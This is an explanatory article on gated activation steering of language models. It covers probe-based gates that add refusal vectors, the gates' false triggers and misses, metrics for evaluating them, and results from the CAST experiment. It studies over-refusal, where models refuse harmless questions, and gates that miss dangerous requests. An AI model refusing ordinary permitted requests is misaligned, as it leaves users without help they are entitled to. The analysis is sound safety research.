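# False triggers and missed cases in gated activation steering

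## How gated steering works and the two ways its gate can fail

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. An operator edits the numbers that the model computes between receiving the prompt and producing the next word, usually by adding one fixed list of numbers to them. Researchers have used it to make models refuse dangerous requests, write less toxic text and answer more factually. Gated activation steering adds a detector, or gate, so that the edit happens only on inputs that need it. The detector can wrongly trigger on a harmless question, which may make the model refuse to answer it, or miss a dangerous request, in which case the model responds as it would without steering.

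### Hidden states and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). It passes each vector through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. The resulting vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state, or activation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

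Information passes from earlier tokens to later ones in two ways, and an edit to a single hidden state spreads through both. Within each layer, an operation called attention mixes the hidden states of earlier tokens into the update for the current one. The text the model generates also becomes part of its input for the tokens that follow.

The paper *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) set out a simple way to find a useful edit. Run the model on two opposite prompts, say one about love and one about hate, and subtract one hidden state from the other at the same layer. The difference is a vector that points from hate towards love. A single pair is noisy, because two prompts always differ in more than one respect, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each of their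 pairs repeats the same multiple-choice question and changes only the answer letter at the end, which cancels most of what has nothing to do with the behaviour. The result is a steering vector:

v = (average hidden state with the behaviour) − (average hidden state without it)

For refusal, the usual recipe is to collect hidden states at the last token of prompts that the model refuses and of prompts that it obeys, and to subtract the second average from the first. During generation the operator then adds the vector at one or more chosen layers:

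h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original hidden state, h′ is the edited one, and α is the strength. If hidden states had only two numbers, with h = (3, 1), v = (0, 2) and α = 1.5, then h′ would be (3, 4). Panickssery and colleagues make this addition at every token after the prompt. People search for a workable α because a small value may have no noticeable effect and a large one ruins the text.

### What a single strength does to ordinary answers

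The term αv doesn't depend on the input, so ungated steering pushes the model equally hard towards refusal on every prompt. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two prompts. One asks for bomb-making instructions under cover of a hypothetical story, and the other asks, "Who created the Superman cartoon character?" With ungated steering, the model may refuse both. Refusing a request that deserved an answer is called over-refusal.

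Unneeded steering also does damage that is less visible than refusals. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) note in *Right Token, Right Time* that many tokens already agree with the behaviour the operator wants. Pushing these tokens further gains little and moves their hidden states away from their range in training, which makes the writing worse. According to *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), such an edit spreads through all later layers and into later tokens, and repeated small edits can compound into "oversteering".

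Turning α down helps with the Superman question but also weakens the refusal of the bomb request. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) calls ungated steering a "propensity knob" for this reason. In the models it studies, which call external tools, a vector that suppresses unwarranted calls also suppresses legitimate ones.

### The gate

A gate puts one more factor into the edit:

h′ = h + g(h)αv

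When the gate g(h) is 0, the hidden state h is unchanged, and when it is 1, steering is applied at full strength. The vector v sets the direction of steering, while g determines only whether or how strongly it is applied. Building g requires choosing a score, a threshold and a layer.

The score usually comes from a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. The weights come from labelled examples, here harmful and harmless requests. A probe can score one token or average over a whole text, as the basic version in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does. A logistic function can convert the sum to a value between 0 and 1 that reads like a probability. The main alternative is a similarity score. The CAST method in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues,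 2024) extracts a second vector that represents the condition, such as harmfulness, and measures how closely the hidden state lines up with it.

The threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no decision. A more lenient threshold catches more harmful requests but also triggers the gate on more harmless ones.

The gate's layer matters because different layers represent different features of the text, and a distinction that is blurred at one layer can be clear at another. The gate can use a different layer from the edit, but it must be an earlier one if the gate's decision is to affect the current token, because the edit can only change layers the model has not yet computed. Lee and colleagues use labelled examples to search for the threshold and layer together.

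A gate can also choose between edits. The tool-use controller in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* has two probes, each of which triggers a different edit. One detects when the model is about to make an unnecessary tool call, and the other detects when it is about to skip a necessary one. If the wrong probe fired, that would be worse than an unneeded edit, because it would steer the model away from the right action.

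### How far one error spreads

In CAST, Lee and colleagues check the condition only while the model processes the prompt, and if the gate fires they add the steering vector at every later step. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) classes CAST as a token-level method, but Lee and colleagues state explicitly that the check does not repeat. A single error therefore affects the whole answer. A false trigger on the Superman question pushes the entire reply towards refusal. If the gate misses the bomb request, the reply stays unsteered even if it turns plainly dangerous halfway through.

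A per-token gate checks again at each step, so one wrong firing edits the hidden state of one token. That edit can still affect the rest of the answer, because later tokens attend to the altered state and any word it changes remains in the text. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) presents a steering method that relies on both effects. The method edits a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, sometimes that token alone, and attention and the text already written carry the change through the rest of the answer.

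The effect of a gate error probably depends a great deal on where in the response it occurs. If the gate misfires as the model chooses its first word, "The" may become "I", which easily leads to a refusal such as "I can't help with that". The same misfire two hundred tokens into a correct answer is more likely to change only a phrase. If the gate misses a token, it can make up for the miss at the next one, unless the model has already generated the harmful detail.

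A gate that checks more often also has more chances to be wrong. If it misfires on 1% of harmless tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one misfire in a harmless 200-token answer is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower that figure, but a small per-token error rate can still affect a large share of answers.

A per-token gate also scores hidden states that its own earlier edits have changed, and Eshraghi and colleagues point out that this feedback loop can oscillate or drift. In the refusal case, the edit might produce an apologetic opening, which might lower the score and close the gate, leaving the unsteered model to finish the reply. A gate that scores only the current token cannot tell one odd token from a sustained drift. As a remedy, Eshraghi and colleagues combine the current score with a running average of recent scores, so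 that a sustained drift makes steering more likely than an isolated dip does.

Graded gates replace the switch with a dial. In DSAS, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, fit a logistic probe at every steered layer and blend the original and the edited hidden state in proportion to its output:

h′ = (1 − g)h + g(h + αv) = h + gαv

For an additive edit, the blend is the same gate equation with g anywhere between 0 and 1, so errors become partial. A harmless token that scores 0.3 gets 30% of the edit, whereas a switch with a threshold of 0.5 would give it none. A harmful token that scores 0.6 gets 60%, which may not be enough. A logistic output never reaches 0, so every token gets at least a little of the edit.

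Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train each probe on averages over whole sentences, because nobody has labels for which token makes a sentence toxic, and then apply it to single tokens. This mismatch is one source of error. However, the layers partly correct for each other. If lower layers have already moved a token away from the unwanted region, the probes above return smaller values and add less.

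Grading the steering strength and checking at every token are separate choices. *Guiding Giants* (Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar, 2025) trains a small network that takes in hidden states at the last prompt token and outputs an overall strength plus a weight for each layer. These values stay fixed for the entire reply, so a mistake that may be mild at any one token still affects the whole reply.

### Four outcomes

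With an on-off gate meant to add a refusal vector to harmful requests, the two prompts from Sheng and colleagues give four possible outcomes.

| Request | Gate | Name | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb instructions, framed as a story | Fires | Correct firing | Gets the push and, if the edit works, refuses |
| Bomb instructions, framed as a story | Stays closed | Miss | Responds as it would without steering |
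| Superman's creator | Fires | False trigger | Gets a push towards refusal that it did not need |
| Superman's creator | Stays closed | Correct silence | Responds as it would without steering |

The terms "miss" and "false trigger" describe the gate's errors, but the model's response to each can vary. After a miss, the model may still refuse to give bomb instructions, because most chat models have their own safety training. The push from a false trigger may be too weak to cause a refusal, though it may still make the answer vaguer or less accurate.

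When the gate correctly stays off, g(h) = 0 and the model computes exactly what it would without steering, so output quality doesn't change. All the damage to harmless requests therefore comes from false triggers, and the total is the number of false triggers times the average harm of each. An operator can reduce the number by making the gate more accurate, or the average harm by making the edit gentler. This calculation is less straightforward for graded gates, because someone must first choose a cut-off for when a token counts as a firing.

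Making the threshold more lenient lets the gate catch some harmful requests it would have missed, but also makes it fire on some harmless ones, and making it stricter does the reverse. How many extra false triggers are acceptable for each miss avoided depends partly on how rare harmful requests are. When harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, even a low false-trigger rate can produce most of the firings.

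### Misses and steering failures

If the model gives the bomb instructions, either the gate stayed closed, which is a miss, or the gate opened and the model complied despite the edit, which is a steering failure. The transcript looks the same in both cases, but the fixes differ. A miss calls for a better probe or a more lenient threshold, while a steering failure calls for a different vector, layer or strength. Loosening the threshold to fix steering failures would only add false triggers.

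Lee and colleagues warn that, in their own method, flaws in the refusal vector can make refusals inconsistent even when the condition fires correctly. This is a general risk, because a probe finds a direction along which two kinds of input differ, and the model may not act on that difference. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as an angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the direction that best causes it. Its main example is invented facts, where a model's hidden states can mark a country as non-existent even though the model still names its capital.

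Some systems can also fail to steer a case after correctly detecting it. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) chooses a steering strength for each input and may find no edit it accepts. The paper therefore reports detector errors separately from what happens after detection.

Overall refusal rates hide all of this. Let r be the share of harmful requests on which the gate fires, s the share of those that the model then refuses, and b the share of missed requests that it refuses unaided. The overall refusal rate on harmful requests is

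rs + (1 − r)b

If b = 0.3, a gate with r = 0.9 and an edit with s = 0.8 give an overall result of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. A gate with r = 0.75 and an edit with s = 0.9 also give 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, even though the weaker part is now the gate rather than the edit.

To distinguish gate misses from steering failures, an experimenter has to record when the gate fired, then rerun the missed requests with the gate forced open. The gate caused the miss if the model now refuses, but if it still complies, even a perfect gate would not have prevented the failure. A per-token gate can also fire correctly but several sentences too late. Whether that counts as a miss or a steering failure depends on how long a delay the experimenter allows.

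## Measuring a gate: curves, base rates and fair comparisons

The formula rs + (1 − r)b splits harmful requests into those the gate catches and those it misses. The same split works for any score and for harmless requests, as long as the gate decides once and reads the activations before any edit changes them.

### From gate errors to scores

Run the model twice on the same prompt, once unsteered and once with ungated steering, and save both answers. A gate that decides once can only produce one of these two: the steered answer if it fires and the unsteered one if it stays closed. So for a set of n prompts,

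gated score = (1/n) Σ [g(x)m₁(x) + (1 − g(x))m₀(x)]

where m₀(x) is the score of the unsteered answer to prompt x, m₁(x) is the score of the steered answer, and g(x) is 1 if the gate fires and 0 otherwise. The score can be anything that applies to one answer at a time, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else.

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the identity holds only on average unless both runs use the same random seed. The gate can also act after the prompt. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, put theirs a few tokens into a model's written reasoning, which works because the steered and unsteered runs share all the text up to that point. For several of their results, they let the gate pick between the two saved answers, which avoids a third long run. An experimenter can then try other thresholds on the same answers. When Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in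 *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared answers picked this way with a real gated run, at least 99.7% agreed.

Rearranging the identity gives

gated score = M₀ + qD

where M₀ is the average unsteered score, q is the share of prompts on which the gate fires, and D is the average change that the edit makes on those prompts. It is tempting to plug in the average change over all prompts instead, since that number is easier to find. This gives the right result only if the prompts that trigger the gate respond to the edit about as well as the rest.

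Multiplying the ungated gain by the gate's firing rate can give a poor estimate of the gated gain, as one of the weaker gates in *REACT* shows. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, three times on 450 harmful requests. Ungated steering at the fifth token of the reasoning produced 18, 11 and 34 more safe answers than no steering. The gate fired on 16% to 18% of the requests, so this shortcut predicts gains of about 3, 2 and 5. With the gate, the number of safe answers actually changed by 0, −3 and −1. These numbers are small, so some of the difference may be luck, but there is no sign that the gate picked out the requests where steering helped.

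The identity fails for a gate that checks at every token. Suppose such a gate fires on the first word of the Superman answer, turns "The" into "I", and then closes. The unsteered model then continues from "I" and might write "I believe it was Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster". Neither saved run contains this answer. A 200-token answer has 2²⁰⁰ possible firing patterns, and the saved runs cover only two of them, never firing and firing at every token. The runs can diverge quickly. In *REACT*, nearly all the benefit of a single edit came through the one next word it changed.

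A per-token gate therefore needs a separate full run at each threshold. So does a graded gate, because an edit at 40% strength can produce an answer that appears at neither 0% nor 100%.

### Effect kept and cost removed

Two ratios express what a gate does to behaviour. On target inputs,

effect kept = (gated score − unsteered score) / (ungated score − unsteered score)

On benign inputs, with damage defined as, say, the share of wrong refusals,

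cost removed = 1 − (gated damage − unsteered damage) / (ungated damage − unsteered damage)

Suppose a model refuses 30% of harmful requests unsteered, 80% with ungated steering and 75% with gated steering. The gate keeps 45 of the 50 added percentage points, or 90% of the effect. Suppose also that ungated steering raises wrong refusals of harmless requests from 4% to 14%, while gated steering raises them only to 5%. The gate then prevents 9 of the 10 added percentage points, or 90% of the increase in wrong refusals.

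These ratios are not the same as recall and the false-trigger rate. For a gate that decides once, the mixture identity gives

effect kept = recall × (average change on caught targets / average change on all targets)

cost removed = 1 − false-trigger rate × (average damage on inputs that trigger the gate / average damage on all benign inputs)

False triggers may do more damage than steering on an average harmless request. If the probe misclassifies a harmless question as harmful, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", the rest of the model may also represent it as harmful, and steering towards refusal would then be more likely to make the model refuse. If the gate fires on 2% of harmless requests and every one of them turns from an answer into a refusal, 2 of the 10 added points remain. The gate then removes 80% of the added refusals, not the 98% that a false-trigger rate of 2% might suggest.

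On target inputs, the share of the edit's effect that the gate keeps can be lower or higher than the gate's recall. It can be lower if the gate mostly catches blatant requests that the model would refuse without the edit, and higher if the requests it misses are ones that the edit could not have changed anyway.

Both ratios become unstable when ungated steering changes little. If ungated steering loses only five correct answers in several hundred, one answer either way moves the share of that loss the gate prevents by 20 percentage points. The effect kept can also be negative, as in the *REACT* run where ungated steering gained 34 safe answers and the gated version lost one.

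### ROC, precision–recall and behavioural curves

Recall and the false-trigger rate both change with the threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-trigger rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. The strictest threshold, at which the gate never fires, is at the bottom left, and the most lenient is at the top right. A gate that fires at random lies on the diagonal between them. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random target input scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

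A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall for the same thresholds. Unlike the ROC curve, it depends on how common targets are. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates this with two sets of 20 examples, one with 10 positives and the other with 5. On both sets, the classifier has a recall of 60%, a false-positive rate of 40% and an accuracy of 60%. Its precision is 60% on the balanced set and 33% on the other. The curve's baseline also depends on the test set, because a random classifier's precision equals the share of positives.

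Because of this sensitivity, many people recommend the area under the precision–recall curve whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that this advice is wrong as a general rule. AUROC counts all false positives equally. The area under the precision–recall curve weights those at a given threshold by the inverse of the share of inputs that score above that threshold, so mistakes among the highest scores count most. Whether this is desirable depends on how harmful each kind of error is, not on how rare positives are. If a miss is much worse than a false trigger, as it might be with bomb instructions, the metric should give most weight to targets with low scores, because those are the ones a gate misses, but the precision–recall area gives them the least.

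According to *Resolving power* (2023), the two areas give the same ranking when one gate is better at every threshold, and they can disagree only if the curves cross. The paper also cautions that precision–recall curves are imprecise estimates when the sample is small and the classes are badly unbalanced.

For most gates, much of the ROC curve is irrelevant. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) points out that even a false-positive rate of 10% can be too high in practice, while AUROC covers rates up to 100%. The paper therefore also measures the area over a narrow range of low false-positive rates. Gates with similar AUROCs can perform very differently when false triggers must be rare. *REACT* tested two gates on an 8-billion-parameter model, one at the first token of the reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.956, and one at the fourth, with 0.978. With thresholds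 that kept false triggers below 5%, the first-token gate caught 60% of harmful requests and the fourth-token gate caught 93%.

A single operating point for each gate is not enough to show which detector is better. A gate with 95% recall and 5% false triggers and another with 85% recall and 1% false triggers could be the same probe with two thresholds. Comparing the detectors requires their full curves, or at least the recall of both at the same false-trigger rate.

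The F1 score combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R). A gate with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 0.72, and so does a gate with 60% precision and 90% recall, although the first misses 40% of targets and the second misses 10%. F1 also changes with the share of targets in the test set, because precision does.

Unlike these numbers, a behavioural curve is based on the model's answers. For each threshold, it plots the added effect on target inputs against the added damage on benign inputs. The strictest threshold is at the origin, where the model behaves as if unsteered, and the most lenient gives the same point as ungated steering. For a gate that decides once, the experimenter can draw the whole curve from the two saved runs.

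If the edit changed every input equally, the behavioural curve would be the ROC curve with rescaled axes. In practice the edit's effect varies, so the behavioural curve weights each caught target by how much the edit improves the answer, and each false trigger by how much harm the edit does. A gate with a good ROC curve can therefore have a poor behavioural curve, for instance if it mainly catches requests that the model already refuses.

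### When harmful requests are rare

ROC and behavioural curves treat target and benign inputs separately, so the share of harmful requests in real traffic doesn't affect them. It has a very large effect on how many firings are wrong. Suppose a gate has a recall of 90% and a false-trigger rate of 2%, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the gate fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 2% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 1,998. On a balanced test set, the same gate looks almost flawless:

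| | One harmful request in 1,000 | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 50,000 |
| Harmless requests | 99,900 | 50,000 |
| Correct firings | 90 | 45,000 |
| False triggers | 1,998 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 4.3% | 97.8% |
| F1 score | 0.08 | 0.94 |

In general, if π is the share of target inputs, r the recall and f the false-trigger rate,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Overlooking π is known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) calculates its effect for a hypothetical site that logs a million events a day, of which 20 belong to attacks. Even if the detector catches every attack event, only two-thirds of its alarms are real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and only about 2% are real at 1 in 1,000. Recall matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm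 rate reduces the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

Low precision is less of a problem for a gate than it looks. Axelsson was concerned that a security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms, but a gate doesn't rely on an officer, and a false trigger can harm only one answer. If the edit turns one in ten of the harmless requests it touches into a refusal, ungated steering causes 9,990 wrong refusals in 100,000 requests and gated steering causes about 200. That is a 98% reduction, at a precision of 4.3%. The gated model still refuses about 200 harmless requests in exchange for steering on 90 harmful ones, some of which it would have refused anyway.

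For half the firings to be correct, the false-trigger rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09%.

### Where to set the threshold

Whether 200 wrong refusals are an acceptable price depends on what each outcome is worth. Let G be the gain from steering a target input and L the loss from steering a benign one, both compared with leaving the input alone. If an input has probability p of being a target, steering it gains pG on average and loses (1 − p)L. Steering is worthwhile when pG exceeds (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

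p > L / (L + G)

This is a form of the rule that Elkan (2001) derives in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for any decision with two options. Elkan warns against measuring different costs from different starting points. A well-known loan dataset, for example, assigns a cost of 1 to rejecting a good customer and 0 to rejecting a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. For a gate, the natural starting point is the unsteered model. A miss then needs no separate penalty, because G already includes what is lost by not steering.

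If G equals L, the gate should fire when a request is more likely harmful than not. If G is 50 times L, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, and the gate should fire on many requests that are almost certainly harmless. Similarly, Elkan notes that a bank can rationally refuse a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

G and L should both reflect what the edit does when the gate fires. If the edit stops only half of the harmful answers it targets, G is half the value of stopping one. If a false trigger causes a refusal one time in ten, L is a tenth of the harm of a wrong refusal, plus any subtler damage. An edit that does less damage on harmless requests and works equally well on harmful ones therefore justifies a gate that fires more readily.

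In the example with 90 correct firings and 1,998 wrong ones, the gate does more good than harm overall if G is more than about 22 times L. A stricter threshold might still do better, because the rule applies to requests exactly at the threshold, and these are less likely to be harmful than the average request that triggers the gate.

The rule also needs p to be a real probability for the actual mix of requests. A logistic probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests learns probabilities for a mix in which half of all requests are harmful. Elkan proves that the way to correct this is to multiply the probe's odds, p/(1 − p), by the real odds of a target and divide by the odds in the training set. If the real rate is one in 1,000 instead of one in two, this means dividing the probe's odds by 999. A probe output of 0.9 then corresponds to a probability of 0.9%, an output of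 0.99 to 9%, and an output of 0.999 to 50%. The 2% threshold corresponds to an output of about 0.95. The correction assumes that harmful requests look the same in deployment as in training and only their share differs, which is doubtful if people invent new ways to disguise them.

Some classifiers rank inputs well but give probabilities that are too extreme. In such cases Elkan recommends finding the threshold empirically. The average net benefit per request is

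πrG − (1 − π)fL

and an experimenter can compute it for every point on the ROC curve and take the highest. Loosening the threshold pays as long as each extra percentage point of false triggers buys more than (1 − π)L/(πG) points of recall. With one harmful request in 1,000 and G at 50 times L, that is about 20 points, so the best threshold lies on the steep left end of the curve. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends net benefit for decisions of this kind, where costs are known and each case stands alone. It assigns AUROC and the precision–recall area to situations where only a limited number of cases can receive a positive label. A gate has no such limit, because steering one request doesn't use up anything that the next one needs.

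Zhang and colleagues choose the threshold more simply, by taking the one with the highest recall among those that keep the false-trigger rate at or below 5%. This is reasonable for a benchmark, where nobody knows G, L or π. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a gate at that cap would fire on almost 5,000 harmless requests out of every 100,000 requests.

### What zero false triggers can prove

A gate that never fires on the benign test prompts may still have a false-trigger rate well above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no firings in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

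(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a gate never fired on the 500 benign prompts in *REACT*, that would only put its false-trigger rate below 0.6%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the gate catches 90% of them, a 0.6% rate means about 600 false triggers for every 90 correct firings, or a precision of 13%. Half of all firings would be correct at a rate of 0.09%, but supporting that rate would take about 3,300 benign prompts without a firing. The same calculation applies to misses. One of the *REACT* gates caught all 90 harmful requests in its development set, which is compatible with missing about one in 30.

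Repeating the test with new random seeds doesn't help much, because a gate that reads only the prompt makes the same decision on the same prompts every time. In the version of CAST that Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison, the gate fired on 1.20% of the benign prompts in each of three runs. The bound also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. The benign prompts Zhang and colleagues used are short general instructions with a median length of nine words, so results on them give little information about long documents or questions about poisons.

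### Comparing with weaker steering and random firing

Lowering the steering strength α reduces damage without a detector, so a fair comparison sets a gate against ungated steering at a strength that does the same damage. Suppose ungated steering at full strength raises refusals of harmful requests by 50 points and wrong refusals by 10, while gated steering raises them by 45 and 1. If ungated steering at 40% of full strength also adds 1 point of wrong refusals and still raises refusals of harmful requests by 38 points, the gate contributes 7 points. This can easily happen when damage grows faster than the wanted effect as α increases.

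In a matched-cost comparison, the experimenter looks for that weaker strength. On the behavioural curve's plot, ungated steering at different strengths traces its own curve from the origin, and the vertical gap between the two curves is what the gate adds. The experimenter needs to run only a few strengths and can interpolate between them, as Sadeghi and Becker do.

A fair comparison has to measure an edit's damage on inputs that matter, not just convenient ones. Sadeghi and Becker ran into this problem with a graded gate that controlled how far an edit rotated the hidden state. They matched edits by how much each one changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences from Wikipedia. In two of their three models, some edits opened the gate two to ten times as wide on the test questions and reviews as on the neutral sentences. Because the gate was nearly shut on the neutral sentences, these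 edits seemed to do little harm, and matching allowed them a larger push on the task. Methods matched on one kind of damage may also differ on another, as when two methods have equal rates of wrong refusal but cause different numbers of factual errors.

The other control accounts for a gate steering less often. A rate-matched random gate fires at random, as often as the real one does overall. For a gate that decides once, this control doesn't need to be run because the mixture identity predicts its result. A gate that fires on a random share q of inputs keeps, on average, a share q of both the effect and the side effects. On the behavioural plot, random gates lie on the straight line from the origin to ungated steering. The gate with 90% recall and 2% false triggers fires on 46% of a balanced test set, so its random counterpart would keep 46% of the effect and remove 54% of the side effects.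 If a real gate lies on that line, its detector does no better than random firing at improving behaviour, whatever its AUROC.

Testing a per-token gate requires actually running the random control. This control is also harder to beat, because steering at a few random tokens may be enough to change a long answer. The random gate should copy how the real firings cluster. If the real gate fires on 5% of tokens, all of them in a fifth of the answers, a random gate that fires on 5% of tokens everywhere would steer nearly every long answer. Any difference in damage could then come from the spread of the edits rather than the detector's quality. Shuffling the real gate's firings within each answer isolates the effect of timing, and moving whole patterns of firings to other answers tests whether the gate selects the right answers to steer.

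As a control, Sadeghi and Becker replace the steering vector with a random direction that has the same side effect on neutral text. This tests whether the particular vector matters. A good vector can pass this test even if the gate's choice of when to apply it is no better than chance, so the control is not a substitute for a random gate.

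## Refusing harmful requests on seven models: the CAST experiment

Lee and colleagues presented Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) at ICLR 2025, and it is a common baseline for newer gated methods. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compare their own method with CAST on toxic text, and *REACT* makes the same comparison on reasoning models. Lee and colleagues steered seven open models towards refusal, first on every prompt and then only when the gate fired. The gate prevented at least 93% of the wrong refusals that ungated steering caused, and in six of the models it kept 76% to 83% of the extra refusals of harmful requests. Later experiments with harder prompts gave much worse results.

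### Building the gate

CAST needs a refusal vector and a condition vector for each layer. For the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests such as "Explain dark matter", with 100 pairs of response openings. Each pair has a refusal ("Sorry I can't") and a compliant opening ("Sure! Let me"). Both versions contain the same harmless instruction, so the difference between them reflects refusal and has little to do with harm. This probably helps explain why the vector pushes the model to refuse almost anything.

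The condition vector is meant to represent harm. Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of the 45 categories in Sorry-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. They paired each with a random Alpaca instruction and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each prompt. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the mean and finds the direction along which the points vary most.

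PCA picks the direction of greatest variation, whatever causes it. Harmful prompts and Alpaca instructions differ in tone, topic and length as well as harmfulness, and the vector can pick up any of these. Lee and colleagues warn that averaging over all tokens may introduce biases related to length.

When a new prompt arrives, CAST projects its hidden state h onto the condition vector c and measures the cosine similarity between h and the projection:

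proj(h) = ((h · c) / (c · c)) c

similarity = (h · proj(h)) / (|h| |proj(h)|)

If c = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. If h is (−3, 4) instead, the projection is (−3, 0) and the similarity is still 0.6. The score therefore measures how much of the hidden state lies along the condition axis, regardless of which way it points. Harmful prompts can score higher or lower than harmless ones, depending on the model and the layer. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a function that squeezes each number in the projection into the range from −1 to 1.)

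A grid search over the first half of the layers then tries many combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction ("fire above" or "fire below") and keeps the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. On Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the chosen gate fires when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. When the gate fires on a prompt, CAST steers the whole answer by adding the refusal vector at layers 15 and 17 to 24, with a strength that Lee and colleagues picked by hand.

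In the CAST experiment, the gate's performance levelled off quickly as training examples were added, so more data doesn't seem to be a way to improve it. The CAST paper suggests that performance depends more on how well the model already represents the concept.

### Results

The test set contained 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, none of them used to build the gate. Each entry in the first three columns of figures gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused. The last two columns are calculated from these percentages, with wrong refusals as the only drawback counted.

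| Model | Unsteered | Ungated | Gated | Effect kept (derived) | Cost removed (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 | 83% | 97.7% |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 | 76% | 97.4% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 | 82% | 99.1% |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 | 83% | 93.0% |
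| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 | 81% | 98.5% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 | 78% | 99.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 | 159% (unstable) | 99.7% |

Ungated steering makes most of these models nearly useless. Hermes 2 Pro refuses 92% of harmless requests without the gate and 2.4% with it. The detector clearly separates these two sets of prompts, because a gate that fired at random and kept 81% of the effect on harmful requests would also keep 81% of the wrong refusals, and this one keeps 1.5%.

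For comparison, Lee and colleagues tested two safety-trained models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones, and Llama 2 13B refused 88.4% and 3.0%. Several of the gated models had similar refusal rates, although the reference models' makers may have defined harm differently. Even NeuralDaredevil, whose developer had removed its refusals, went from refusing 26% of harmful requests to 83%.

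The refusal counts also give bounds on the gate's recall. On Hermes 2 Pro, gated steering added 288 refusals of harmful requests, each of which required the gate to fire, so recall was at least 64%. The gated model still failed to refuse 75 harmful requests. Ungated steering failed on only 9, so the gate must have missed at least 66, and recall was at most 85%. These bounds assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt under the same steering. Gated steering added 7 refusals on 500 harmless requests. Ungated steering made the model refuse nearly all of these requests, so the gate's false-trigger rate was probably around 1.5%.

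Danube 3 has the lowest harmful refusal rate of the gated models, mostly because steering fails to produce a refusal even when it is applied. Ungated steering, which is applied to every request, still left 103 of the 450 harmful requests unrefused. Gated steering left 136, so about three-quarters of those failures would remain even with a perfect gate. For Hermes 2 Pro, improving the gate would help more than improving the steering.

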